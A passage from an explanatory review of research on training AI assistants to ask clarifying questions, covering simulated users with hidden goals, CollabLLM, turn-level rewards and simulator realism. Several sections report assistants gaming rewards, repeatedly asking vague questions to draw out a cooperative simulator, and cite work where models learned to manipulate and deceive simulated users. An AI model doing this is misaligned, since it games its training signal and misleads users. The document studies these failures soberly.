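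Xu, Lin and Ma also examined 79 questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark, that had two valid readings but only one accepted by the answer key. The models' accuracy was 25 percent by that key and 57 percent when either reading counted. The accepted reading also depends on who wrote the question. When several rows tie for first place, the correct answer in BIRD is one of them, while in two older datasets it is usually all of them. A model that learns to score well on one of these datasets has learned the question writers' preferred readings, which may not be the most common ones among the model's users.

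These models improved without new training when a separate first step decided whether a request could be read in more than one way, and the system then answered each reading separately. The share of ambiguous requests that had every reading covered was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer, and the method was no less precise on clear requests.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model by rewarding it for covering all valid readings of an ambiguous request and for not adding spurious readings to a clear one. This requires only examples that list more than one valid answer, not clarifying questions or a live requester. A preference pair can't record that several answers are valid, because it has to mark one as better.

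## Training with simulated users who have hidden goals

The pipelines described so far start with a prompt, and the judge has to guess its purpose. Some researchers instead start with a goal, have a model turn it into an incomplete request, and hide the goal from the assistant. A simulated user, which is a model playing the requester, is given the goal and can answer the assistant's questions. The judge then compares the finished work with the goal. There is still no real person behind the request, but the judge can now mark the assistant down for misreading it.

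### The procedure step by step

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to write descriptions for an image generator. Each hidden goal was a detailed photograph description that a person had written for an existing dataset.

1. A model splits the description into separate details, such as the colour of a car, and writes a yes-or-no check for each one.
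2. A program picks between 1 and 15 details to hide, and a model rewrites the rest as a short, natural request.
3. The assistant reads the request and asks a question. The simulated user answers from the full description, without volunteering anything else. They repeat this once for every hidden detail.
4. The assistant writes the description that it thinks the user wants.
5. A judge applies the checks for the hidden details to this description. The reward is the share of checks that it passes.
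6. The program runs the conversation 32 times for each request. Training makes the assistant's messages more likely if they come from conversations with above-average rewards, and less likely if they come from the others.

| | Full goal | Conversation | Final description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | sees it | takes part | doesn't see it |
| Assistant | doesn't see it | takes part | writes it |
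| Judge | sees the checks for hidden details | doesn't see it | scores it |

This pipeline picks an intent $g$ before it writes the prompt $x$, so the judge can score the final description $y$ by its value under that intent, $u(y,g)$, and doesn't need to weigh other readings of the prompt.

Before training, the assistant (Qwen3-8B) recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details, and afterwards it recovered 78.2 percent. When it wasn't allowed to ask anything, it recovered 14.8 percent before training and 13.6 percent after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Comparing the 32 attempts within each group probably helped, because a detail that is easy to guess turns up in most of the attempts and gives none of them an advantage.

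The trained assistant's questions were also about 22 to 37 words longer each, so counting questions understates how much a user has to read. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered less.

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs. With the trained assistant, people produced images closer to the photographs, answered fewer questions and spent less time. The participants were real people, but the researchers had assigned their goals too.

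### CollabLLM and the value of a finished conversation

An assistant can do more than ask questions. It can also write a draft and wait for corrections, or suggest something the user hasn't thought of. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score any message by how well the conversation is likely to turn out after it. Their multiturn-aware reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

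where $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the assistant's next message and $g$ is the hidden goal. The letter $f$ stands for the rest of the conversation, which could go in many directions, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over these. The score of the whole conversation, $R$, has three parts:

$$R = \text{match with the goal} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

The first part compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct solution to a problem. The second penalizes length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The third is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

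Nobody can compute the average score over all possible conversations, so a program simulates three continuations of at most two turns each and averages their scores. Developers can use this average directly as a reward, or use it to rank several messages and make preference pairs for DPO.

### A week of dinners

A hidden goal can reverse a preference label, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the goal is a week of dinners with five requirements: the meals must feed four people, contain no nuts, need no oven, take at most 30 minutes and use ingredients from one small supermarket. The simulated user writes only "Plan a week of dinners for us." Response A is a complete menu with recipes. Response B asks whether there is anything the family can't eat or cook.

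A judge that sees only the request and the first reply scores A at 8 out of 10 and B at 3, because B contains no dinners. A becomes the chosen answer.

Another judge scores the outcome against the goal. After A, the simulated user complains about a roast and a peanut sauce, and the revised menus in three continuations meet one, two and three of the five requirements, or 0.40 on average. After B, the menus meet three, four and five, or 0.80. Reading a menu costs 0.10, a question with its answer costs 0.05, and so does a complaint. (The example leaves out the engagement rating.)

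| | A, menu at once | B, question first |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the first reply alone | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Share of the goal met at the end | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cost of reading and writing | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score for the outcome | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Judging by the outcome makes B the chosen answer. But if another simulated user sends the same words and only wants some ideas, A is the better response. It satisfies this user at once and scores 0.90, while B scores 0.85 because the user has to answer a needless question first.

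If a share $s$ of the simulated users has requirements like the first one's, B is better on average when

$$0.65s + 0.85(1-s) > 0.15s + 0.90(1-s)$$

which holds if $s$ is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. How the pipeline makes its pairs matters as well. At a share of 30 percent, B is worth 0.79 on average and A about 0.68. Yet if the pipeline makes one pair per simulated user, A is the chosen answer in 70 percent of the pairs, and DPO would learn to prefer it. This is the Borda count problem again. Developers can avoid it by using the scores themselves as rewards or by averaging over users before they label the pair.

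Wu and colleagues report a similar disagreement in their own experiments. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately gave code that also removed common words, which the user didn't want. The other asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge that rated the helpfulness of each first reply preferred the code. Scoring each first reply against the user's goal gave both zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored far higher only when the score included later turns. So a judge that is given the goal can still undervalue a question if it isn't shown the conversation that follows.

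### How well CollabLLM works

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In the writing task, the hidden goal was an article from the website Medium, and the BLEU score measured how much of the article's wording appeared in the final document. The hidden goals in the other two tasks were a coding problem and a competition mathematics problem.

| | Documents, BLEU | Code that passes tests | Correct mathematics answers |
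|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Same model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, trained with DPO during simulation | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an 18.5 percent improvement in task performance, which is the average relative gain over the best baseline. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in the writing task, but the training reward included an AI judge's rating of engagement.

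The tendency to request clarification carried over to a question-answering test that the model had not trained on. CollabLLM responded to 53 percent of the ambiguous questions with a request for clarification, compared with 16 percent for the original Llama. It also made more unnecessary requests, answering 72 percent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 percent for Llama.

In one study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and people spent 10.4 percent less time than with the original model. The participants chose from a list of topics, so many of them probably had no strong wishes before they started. Some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

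### Several users who ask the same question

CollabLLM scores a message against one goal at a time. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead score it by how well it serves several users who typed the same words but meant different things. They used questions that people typed into Google and for which annotators found more than one correct answer. Each distinct answer represents a simulated user who wants it.

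To score a clarifying question, a model writes each user's reply to it, and the assistant then answers each user separately. The score is the share of the $k$ users who get the answer they wanted:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wants, $\hat y_i$ is the one they get, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two users ask about "football", and one means soccer and the other American football. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if both then get the right answer. In a tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

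Zhang and colleagues sampled six clarifying questions for each query and labelled pairs of them twice, once using an ordinary reward model without access to later turns and once using the share of satisfied users. The table shows F1, which is highest when a system finds all the expected answers without adding wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
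| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, labels from the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Both cases used the same candidate questions, so the gain of 4 to 6 points came from the labels. This is close to a test of whether one-turn judging causes the shortage of good clarifying questions. But the better labels differed in two ways, since they used both the later turns and the answers users wanted.

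The models in the table learned what to ask but not when to ask it. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer directly reached an F1 score of only 24.3. Its decisions to ask matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a question isn't worth asking if the model can't use the reply, so matching the human labels isn't quite the right target.

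The method also treats every reading as equally common. If nine in ten searchers mean soccer, a direct answer about soccer satisfies 90 percent of them but still scores 0.5. The simulated user also knows the answer, which a person asking a question normally doesn't. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but some of the rest may have contained hints. This could help explain why asking for clarification also improved results on questions with only one correct answer.

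### A list of intents for a research report

Misreading a request wastes more time when an assistant works for half an hour before it delivers anything. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to question users before a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a long report, starts work. Each hidden goal is a list of intents. The "shallow" intents are constraints that a model removes from a detailed research task to leave a vague request. The "deep" intents come from the rubric for grading reports on that task, from which a model picks requirements, such as a focus on market structure, that no search could settle because they depend on what the user cares about.

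The team started with only 50 tasks and arranged possible questions in a graph, since some questions make sense only after others have been answered. Following different paths through the graph gave 371 conversations with 2,347 turns. In a later stage of training, the assistant also talked to a simulated user. A program flagged questions that repeated earlier ones or were unrelated to the list, and a model answered the rest.

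The reward for a question depends mainly on how close its meaning is to an intent on the list. The assistant also gets a bonus for asking one thing at a time.

After training, 36 percent of the assistant's questions matched an intent on the simulated user's list, and the assistant uncovered 27 percent of all listed intents. CollabLLM scored 18 and 13 percent on these two measures, and the clarification step built into OpenAI's research agent scored 11 and 7 percent. The paper swaps the definitions of the measures in one place, but its analysis of longer conversations fits the definitions used here.

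The reports also improved. With Qwen's research agent, the overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 39.4 without clarification to 43.7, compared with 41.9 when CollabLLM asked the questions. However, the deep intents came from the benchmark's grading rubrics, so an assistant that asked good questions learned part of what the reports would be graded on. This probably inflates the gain over not asking. On another benchmark, which uses profiles of real people, the personalization score rose from 5.73 to 6.17, and CollabLLM's questions raised it almost as much, to 6.11.

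### Rewards for individual turns

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which messages helped. A good question in the first turn and a pointless one in the third get the same credit if the result is right. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train another model to predict the final score from the assistant's messages and use its predictions to divide the score among the turns. In one set of experiments, this raised accuracy in mathematics tutoring from 29.1 to 32.5 percent and the share of correct medical diagnoses from 65.1 to 69.2 percent. Human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method's picks matched 48 of their 64 choices.

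Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question for how much its answer reveals about the goal:

$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(g \mid h, \text{question}, \text{answer}) - \log P(g \mid h)\Big]$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives to the text of the hidden goal, and $L$ is the length of that text in tokens. If an answer triples this probability, the difference in brackets is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds confusion earns a negative reward. The simulated user reveals information only when asked a specific question, because otherwise the assistant could collect rewards by asking vague ones.

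The experiments used customer-service tasks, with training only on tasks from a shop. On 50 airline tasks, the agent succeeded 17.3 percent of the time with the trained questioner and 14.3 percent without any questions. When an AI judge rewarded the questioner for the quality of its questions instead, success fell to 8.0 percent, although the two methods did equally well on shop tasks. A question can evidently look good without drawing out useful information. But 50 tasks is a small sample, and the agent succeeded only 16 percent of the time even when it had the full goal from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information about the goal.

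Turn-level rewards give an assistant more precise feedback, but they still depend on the same hidden goals. If a goal leaves out something a real user would care about, rewarding each turn trains the assistant more efficiently toward the same incomplete goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead takes the reward from the simulated user itself. Assistants trained this way met more of the requirements on a checklist than those trained with an external judge.

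### Where the goals come from

Most of the goals in these studies are texts that people wrote for another purpose, such as photo descriptions, articles and mathematics problems. Task specifications are convenient because they are detailed and often come with a test of success, so researchers only need to make the request vaguer. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a method that automatically rewrites precise specifications as underspecified prompts. In CollabLLM, the simulated user reads the whole goal and is told to start with "vague or incomplete demands".

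In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) test models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. Each goal consists of two to six facts that must be true at the end, and a program hides some of them from the model being tested. A second model plays the user, who knows all the facts, and answers the tested model's questions. Because the goals are exact, checking the result requires no judgement, but few everyday requests have goals like this.

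Personas make synthetic prompts more varied but rarely include a reason for the request, so a model has to invent one, as in Zhu and colleagues' pipeline. A hidden-goal pipeline could give that reason to both the simulated user and the judge.

Logs of real conversations come closest to showing what people want. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, builds simulated conversations from WildChat. A real person had a goal in each original conversation, and their corrections may reveal part of it. But a model that summarises the conversation as a goal has to guess whatever the person never mentioned, just as an AI judge does.

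### What a hidden goal restores

When a simulated user has a hidden goal, a label can be checked against that goal. In the dinner example, the menu with the peanut sauce is wrong for the first simulated user, even if it looks good to a judge who reads only the request. The assistant can also find out that it misread the request, and so learn that asking is worthwhile. When a model writes a prompt with no goal behind it, the label can't be checked this way and the assistant can't get this feedback.

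A simulated user's hidden goal doesn't show how common that goal is among real people. In the dinner example, asking about dietary restrictions is worthwhile if at least one user in eleven has them, but the share in the training data depends on which goals the developers collected or generated. The pipeline also determines which details the request leaves out. A program that deletes details at random will sometimes delete one that nobody would forget to mention, while a real person with a broken oven may not realise that it matters until they see a recipe for a roast.

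These goals are also fully set before the conversation starts. One participant in the CollabLLM study liked the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". A simulated user with a fixed list can't discover a new wish this way, and a suggestion that isn't on the list adds nothing to the reward for matching the goal.

Finally, a judge can read the written goal literally or charitably. A dinner plan that serves the same nut-free stew for four, seven nights in a row, could meet all five requirements, and there is no real family to object to the repetition.

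## Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Researchers often test an assistant with the same kind of simulated user they trained it with. A good score on such a test doesn't show that the assistant is better for people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare some of the results. People detected no improvement from training with the most common kind of simulated user, a chat model told to act like a person, but they did detect one from training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages.

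### One assistant and four simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained an assistant from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, in separate runs that differed only in the simulated user. Qwen3-32B read real conversations from WildChat and summarised what each person was trying to achieve. The simulated user and two AI judges received this summary, but the assistant did not. After a conversation of up to five exchanges, each judge rated from 0 to 10 how well the assistant had served the person's goal, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise the average rating. One run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

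All four simulated users in the main experiment were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- In plain role-play, the model gets the goal and instructions to behave like a human user, and it writes all of the user's messages. The instructions come from CollabLLM.
- In role-play with a real opening, the first message comes from the WildChat conversation and the model writes the rest.
- In role-play with personas, the opening is also real, and the model may be told to be impatient, to wander off topic or to type carelessly.
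- The fine-tuned simulator trained on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, so it predicts what a person would type next. It also starts from a real opening.

In the study with people, each participant picked a writing task from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it, including who would read it. They then saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they preferred. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

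| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against the original model | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original model | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Participants often described replies from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context. That assistant tended to lose when participants wanted a short reply or a strict format.

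Only the fine-tuned simulator, not plain role-play, had real opening messages, so we can't tell from this study whether the openings or the later messages caused the difference. Suh and colleagues separated the two effects on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three AI judges not used in training check it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

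| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for only part of the gap. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60 percent of comparisons against the one trained with a role-playing user given the same real openings, so the later messages matter too. Personas added little, as the assistant trained with them won 51 percent of comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error.

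Using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to play the user with personas didn't help much either. The share of requirements met went from 57.7 to 59.2 percent, which is not a significant gain. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, which met 60.7 percent of requirements with a simulator of 7 billion parameters, 61.5 percent with 14 billion and 64.8 percent with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

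The advantage also depended on the task. Compared with plain role-play, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. This pattern would make sense if the simulator helps mainly by conveying what people want, which matters little when an answer is either right or wrong.

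### How much comes from real people's words

The better simulator was trained on a large supply of real requests, along with follow-up messages that showed whether people had got what they wanted, so a pipeline that has only synthetic prompts can't produce it.

In another experiment, Suh and colleagues used no simulated user. They gave the assistant real WildChat conversations cut off partway, had it write the next reply, and had the same judges score only that reply. The resulting assistant met 61.0 percent of the WildBench requirements, almost exactly as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3 percent of direct comparisons with that assistant. It beat all three assistants trained with role-playing users.

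WildBench favours this method because the benchmark also tests single replies to real conversations. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from real conversations, with simulation adding a smaller benefit in longer exchanges.

The assistants in these experiments were small. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench when the experiment was repeated with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but nobody knows whether a much larger assistant, which may already cope with vague and impatient users, would gain as much. The study with people covered only writing tasks in English, and participants chose their goals from a list.

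Role-playing users have been useful in other studies. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with a role-playing model, and people were more satisfied with it than with the original. Pranav M R and colleagues also used a role-playing user to train an assistant to ask about images, and the assistant helped real people. In both cases the simulated user had a long, detailed goal, such as a whole article or a full description of a photograph. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the role-playing model had a short summary and had to invent everything else the person might care about. This could explain the different results, although the studies also used different models, tasks and rewards.

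### Assistants that exploit a cooperative user

Plain role-play did raise the judges' scores in conversations with the role-playing model itself. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with, including one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, in which people mostly talked to newer models. The table gives the judges' average score out of 100. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because some simulated users lead to higher scores whichever assistant they talk to.

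| Simulated user in the test | Original model | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A test with only the role-playing user would have shown a 20-point gain for plain role-play and no real difference between the two trained assistants, but the other rows show a gap of almost 10 points between them.

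An assistant can also learn to exploit a particular simulator. Deng and colleagues, who reward a question for how much its answer reveals about the simulated customer's hidden goal, saw this in early experiments. Their standard simulated customer was instructed to reveal information gradually, and it answered questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by disclosing the next part of its goal. The model learned to ask such questions repeatedly, earning high rewards without having to identify what was missing.

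The team trained with a stricter simulated customer, which answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." They switched back to the cooperative one for testing.

Neither version of the simulated customer necessarily behaves like a real one. Some people who hear "anything else?" remember something important, and others say no without thinking. By making the simulated customer stricter, the team chose to treat open questions as bad questions. That is a reasonable fix for the exploit, but it doesn't show how often open questions work on real people. All the reported experiments with this method used simulated customers.

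Even the strict version can reveal more than the question asked for. In one published example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking whether she still wants to proceed gets a reward of −0.05, while asking how she wants to pay gets 0.65. The simulated customer answers the payment question with a gift card number, but also repeats the colour, material and size of the old pair, so some of the reward may come from those details.

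An assistant can still exploit a simulator that was fine-tuned on real messages. Suh and colleagues point out that their simulator learned from conversations with older assistants. As the new assistant changes during training, it steers conversations into situations absent from that data, where the simulator's messages may become unrealistic and easy to exploit. One remedy is to start from many points in real conversations and simulate only a turn or two. But an assistant trained this way may never learn that a question can help several turns later, which was a main reason for simulating conversations. Another remedy is to keep collecting new conversations with real people.

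### An audit of a simulated user's answers

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R and colleagues checked for this kind of exploitation. They instructed the simulated user to answer only what the assistant asked, give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. After training, the assistant recovered almost three times as many hidden image details as before, either because it asked better questions or because it found wordings that made the simulated user say too much.

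The audit covered two assistants, one trained with a patient user, who answers every question, and the other with an impatient user, who may stop at any point. For 667 answers to each assistant, a model recorded which hidden details the answer revealed and whether the question had asked for each detail specifically, only named the topic, or not asked for it at all.

| | Trained with a patient user | Trained with an impatient user |
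|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details that an answer revealed | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that revealed more than one | 31% | 20% |
| Revealed details that the question asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details whose topic the question named | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details that were volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Questions the simulated user deflected | 5% | 15% |

The simulated user almost never volunteered a detail on an unrelated subject, so the assistant had to ask about the right things. But nearly a third of the answers to the first assistant broke the rule of giving one detail at a time. For example, one test image shows a road sign with a black horse and buggy facing right, and a single question about what is on the sign could bring out both the picture and the direction.

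Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants do not simply exploit the simulated user. The figures support this, with two reservations. The audit didn't include the untrained assistant, so it can't show whether training made answers with several details more common. The same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user, judged the results and did the audit, so it may have overlooked its own habits.

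The best evidence against exploitation comes from the 76 people who used the assistant, writing their own requests and answering its questions. With the trained assistant, the final descriptions moved about twice as far towards the reference description as with the untrained model (0.035 against 0.018 on a measure of similarity in meaning), and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Its questions evidently lead real people to give fuller answers too, so a simulated user that sometimes gives two details at once may be fairly realistic.

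The same study revealed a clear difference between simulated and real users. The simulated impatient user stopped at random, with a probability of

$$P(\text{at most } b \text{ answers}) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

where $B$ is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask. This makes stopping more likely as the conversation goes on, but how useful the questions are has no effect. Real participants answered 2.8 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and propose building this into future simulators.

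Training with the impatient user brought no clear benefit, even in simulation. When tested with an impatient user, the assistant trained with a patient user recovered 69.1 percent of the hidden details, and the one trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9 percent. Adding a realistic-sounding trait such as impatience to a simulated user therefore does not necessarily improve the assistant.

### Measuring realism

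Before Suh and colleagues' study, Naous, Laban and colleagues built "user language models" that write the user's side of a conversation (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025). They trained Llama models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write an opening message, respond to the assistant and end the conversation when a person would. Only some of their tests involve real people's behaviour.

| Property | How the researchers tested it | Standard of comparison |
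|---|---|---|
| Wording | how well the model predicts each next word | messages from real users |
| Variety | how often opening messages use new words | opening messages from real users |
| Ending | whether the model stops at the right point | where real conversations ended |
| Keeping to the user's role | whether it refuses to do the assistant's job | staged conversations |
| Keeping to the goal | whether it declines an unrelated suggestion | staged conversations |

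The team measured wording by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On messages from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations with real people, the larger user model scored 7.4 and an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size scored 36.3. In the test of variety, the user model scored 94.6 percent, real users 94.0 percent and GPT-4o playing a user 74.4 percent.

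Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants make worse simulated users. Chat models are trained to be cooperative, thorough and clear, while people often leave things out and reveal what they want gradually. Models trained to play the user did so better when they started from a base model, which only continues text, than from one already tuned as an assistant. The team suspects that the synthetic data used for instruction tuning differs too much from what users write. If so, a model trained on invented requests may be a particularly poor source of realistic ones.

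Researchers have to give a user model a goal to direct it to the task they want to study, but a complete goal makes the model less realistic, because it just repeats what it has been given. Naous and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o summarise each conversation's purpose without the details. Giving the user model this summary lowered its perplexity on PRISM from 14.9 to 7.4. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the user model then had to predict, so part of the improvement comes from information a simulator wouldn't normally have.

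The staged test checks whether a simulated user keeps to its goal. The user asks who sang a certain song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and offers to talk about unusual instruments instead. A good simulated user declines, and the user models did better at this than role-playing assistants did. Keeping to the goal is useful in training because a hidden goal can serve as a standard only if the simulated user keeps pursuing it. But it isn't the same as being realistic, since some real people would accept the offer.

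The success rate of a GPT-4o assistant on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent when a user model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, and it probably is, because the user model's messages are much closer to real ones. But a simulator can also lower the score by explaining a problem worse than a person would. To find out which figure is more realistic, people would have to bring the same problems to the same assistant.

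Other simulators, such as those in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also rate the assistant from the user's point of view. Such ratings led to gains on a checklist, but those gains don't show whether the person being simulated would have given the same ratings. Letting the simulated user decide the reward can also be dangerous. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive those users.

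A simulator can become more realistic on several measures without producing a better assistant. Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations and used nine measures to compare each simulator's next message with what the person had written. The fine-tuned simulator was closer to the person on six, including length, typing errors, meaning and when to stop, while the role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. Neither kind was clearly closer on average word length, capital letters or parts of speech. Only some of the nine measures, such as closeness in meaning, roughly matched the quality of the assistants trained with the simulators.

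### The regress objection

A developer might give every simulated user a hidden goal but have a model write the goals. A sceptic can object that this only moves the guesswork to an earlier step. Instead of an AI judge guessing what a prompt is for, one model guesses what people want, another turns that guess into a prompt, and the judge compares the answer with the first model's guess.

Suppose a model generates the goals of simulated users who request a short bio of Alex, and 90 percent of them want a professional bio while 10 percent want a dating profile. With the values used earlier, writing a professional bio at once is worth 0.92 on average to these users and asking what the bio is for is worth 0.80, so the assistant learns not to ask. If only 40 percent of real people want a professional bio, writing one at once is worth 0.52 to them on average, and asking is still worth 0.80. The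 assistant learned the wrong habit because the mix of simulated goals didn't match the real one, even though every score in the training data was correct for its goal.

Summaries of real conversations reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suh and colleagues give an example from WildChat in which someone asks for a website as a PDF and the assistant explains how to convert it. The person replies, "Can you do that for me?" The summary includes only the user's wish to convert a website into a PDF. A judge that relied on the summary could count clear instructions as a success, even though the person wanted the file.

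If a simulated user's goal is fixed in advance, it is still possible to see when a response is based on a wrong guess about what the user wants, even if a model wrote the goal. For example, a professional bio scores only 0.2 when the simulated user wants a dating profile, but a judge that assumed the user wanted a professional bio would give it full marks.

The reward that Deng and colleagues use makes the two sides of this argument precise. They show that, leaving aside the adjustment for length, the reward for a question equals

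$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid g, \text{question}, h)}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, h)}$$

where $g$ is the hidden goal and $h$ is the conversation so far. The derivation assumes that asking a question doesn't change the goal. The upper term is the probability of the answer from a user with this particular goal, which the assistant can't influence by guessing confidently. The lower term is the probability of the same answer averaged over all possible goals, each weighted by how likely the model considers it. A question earns a high reward when its answer distinguishes the true goal from the others. The sceptic's complaint concerns those weights, and also how often each $g$ appears in training. It doesn't affect the fact that the answer is checked against something the assistant didn't choose.

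Fixed goals also let developers correct some mistakes. If a developer stores the score for each goal separately and later learns that only 40 percent of people want a professional bio, they can recalculate the averages without judging the responses again, and the clarifying question will then rank first. Ordinary labels on synthetic prompts can't be corrected this way because they don't record which reading the judge assumed. But the correction works only for goals that the pipeline included. If some people need the bio for the programme at Alex's funeral and no model wrote that goal, there are no scores for it to include in the averages.

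## Judging by what a reasonable requester would want

Training with hidden goals requires simulated users. A simpler fix, the reasonable-requester standard, leaves the prompt unchanged and has the judge rate how good a response would be for a reasonable person who sent that prompt in that setting. The setting is whatever the assistant can see besides the prompt, such as the product it runs in, the developer's instructions and any earlier messages.

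Under this standard, a label on a synthetic prompt is a claim about what the people who send such prompts would want. That claim can be wrong, even though the standard doesn't recover anyone's intent.

### Three versions of the standard

"A reasonable person" can mean several things here:

- The likeliest sender has the most common intent behind these words, and the judge ignores all other intents.
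- The whole range of senders includes everyone who might plausibly send the prompt, and each intent counts in proportion to how common it is.
- The sensible sender is an idealized person who mentions whatever the assistant needs to know. When such a person leaves out a detail, the assistant can assume the usual case.

All three score a response by its average value over the possible intents, as before. They differ in the weight $w(g \mid x,c)$ that intent $g$ gets when someone sends prompt $x$ in setting $c$. For the likeliest sender, one intent has all the weight. For the whole range, $w$ is the real share of senders with each intent. For the sensible sender,

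$$w(g \mid x,c) = \frac{p(g \mid c)\,s(x \mid g,c)}{\sum_h p(h \mid c)\,s(x \mid h,c)}$$

where $s(x \mid g,c)$ is the chance that a sensible person with intent $g$ would write exactly $x$.

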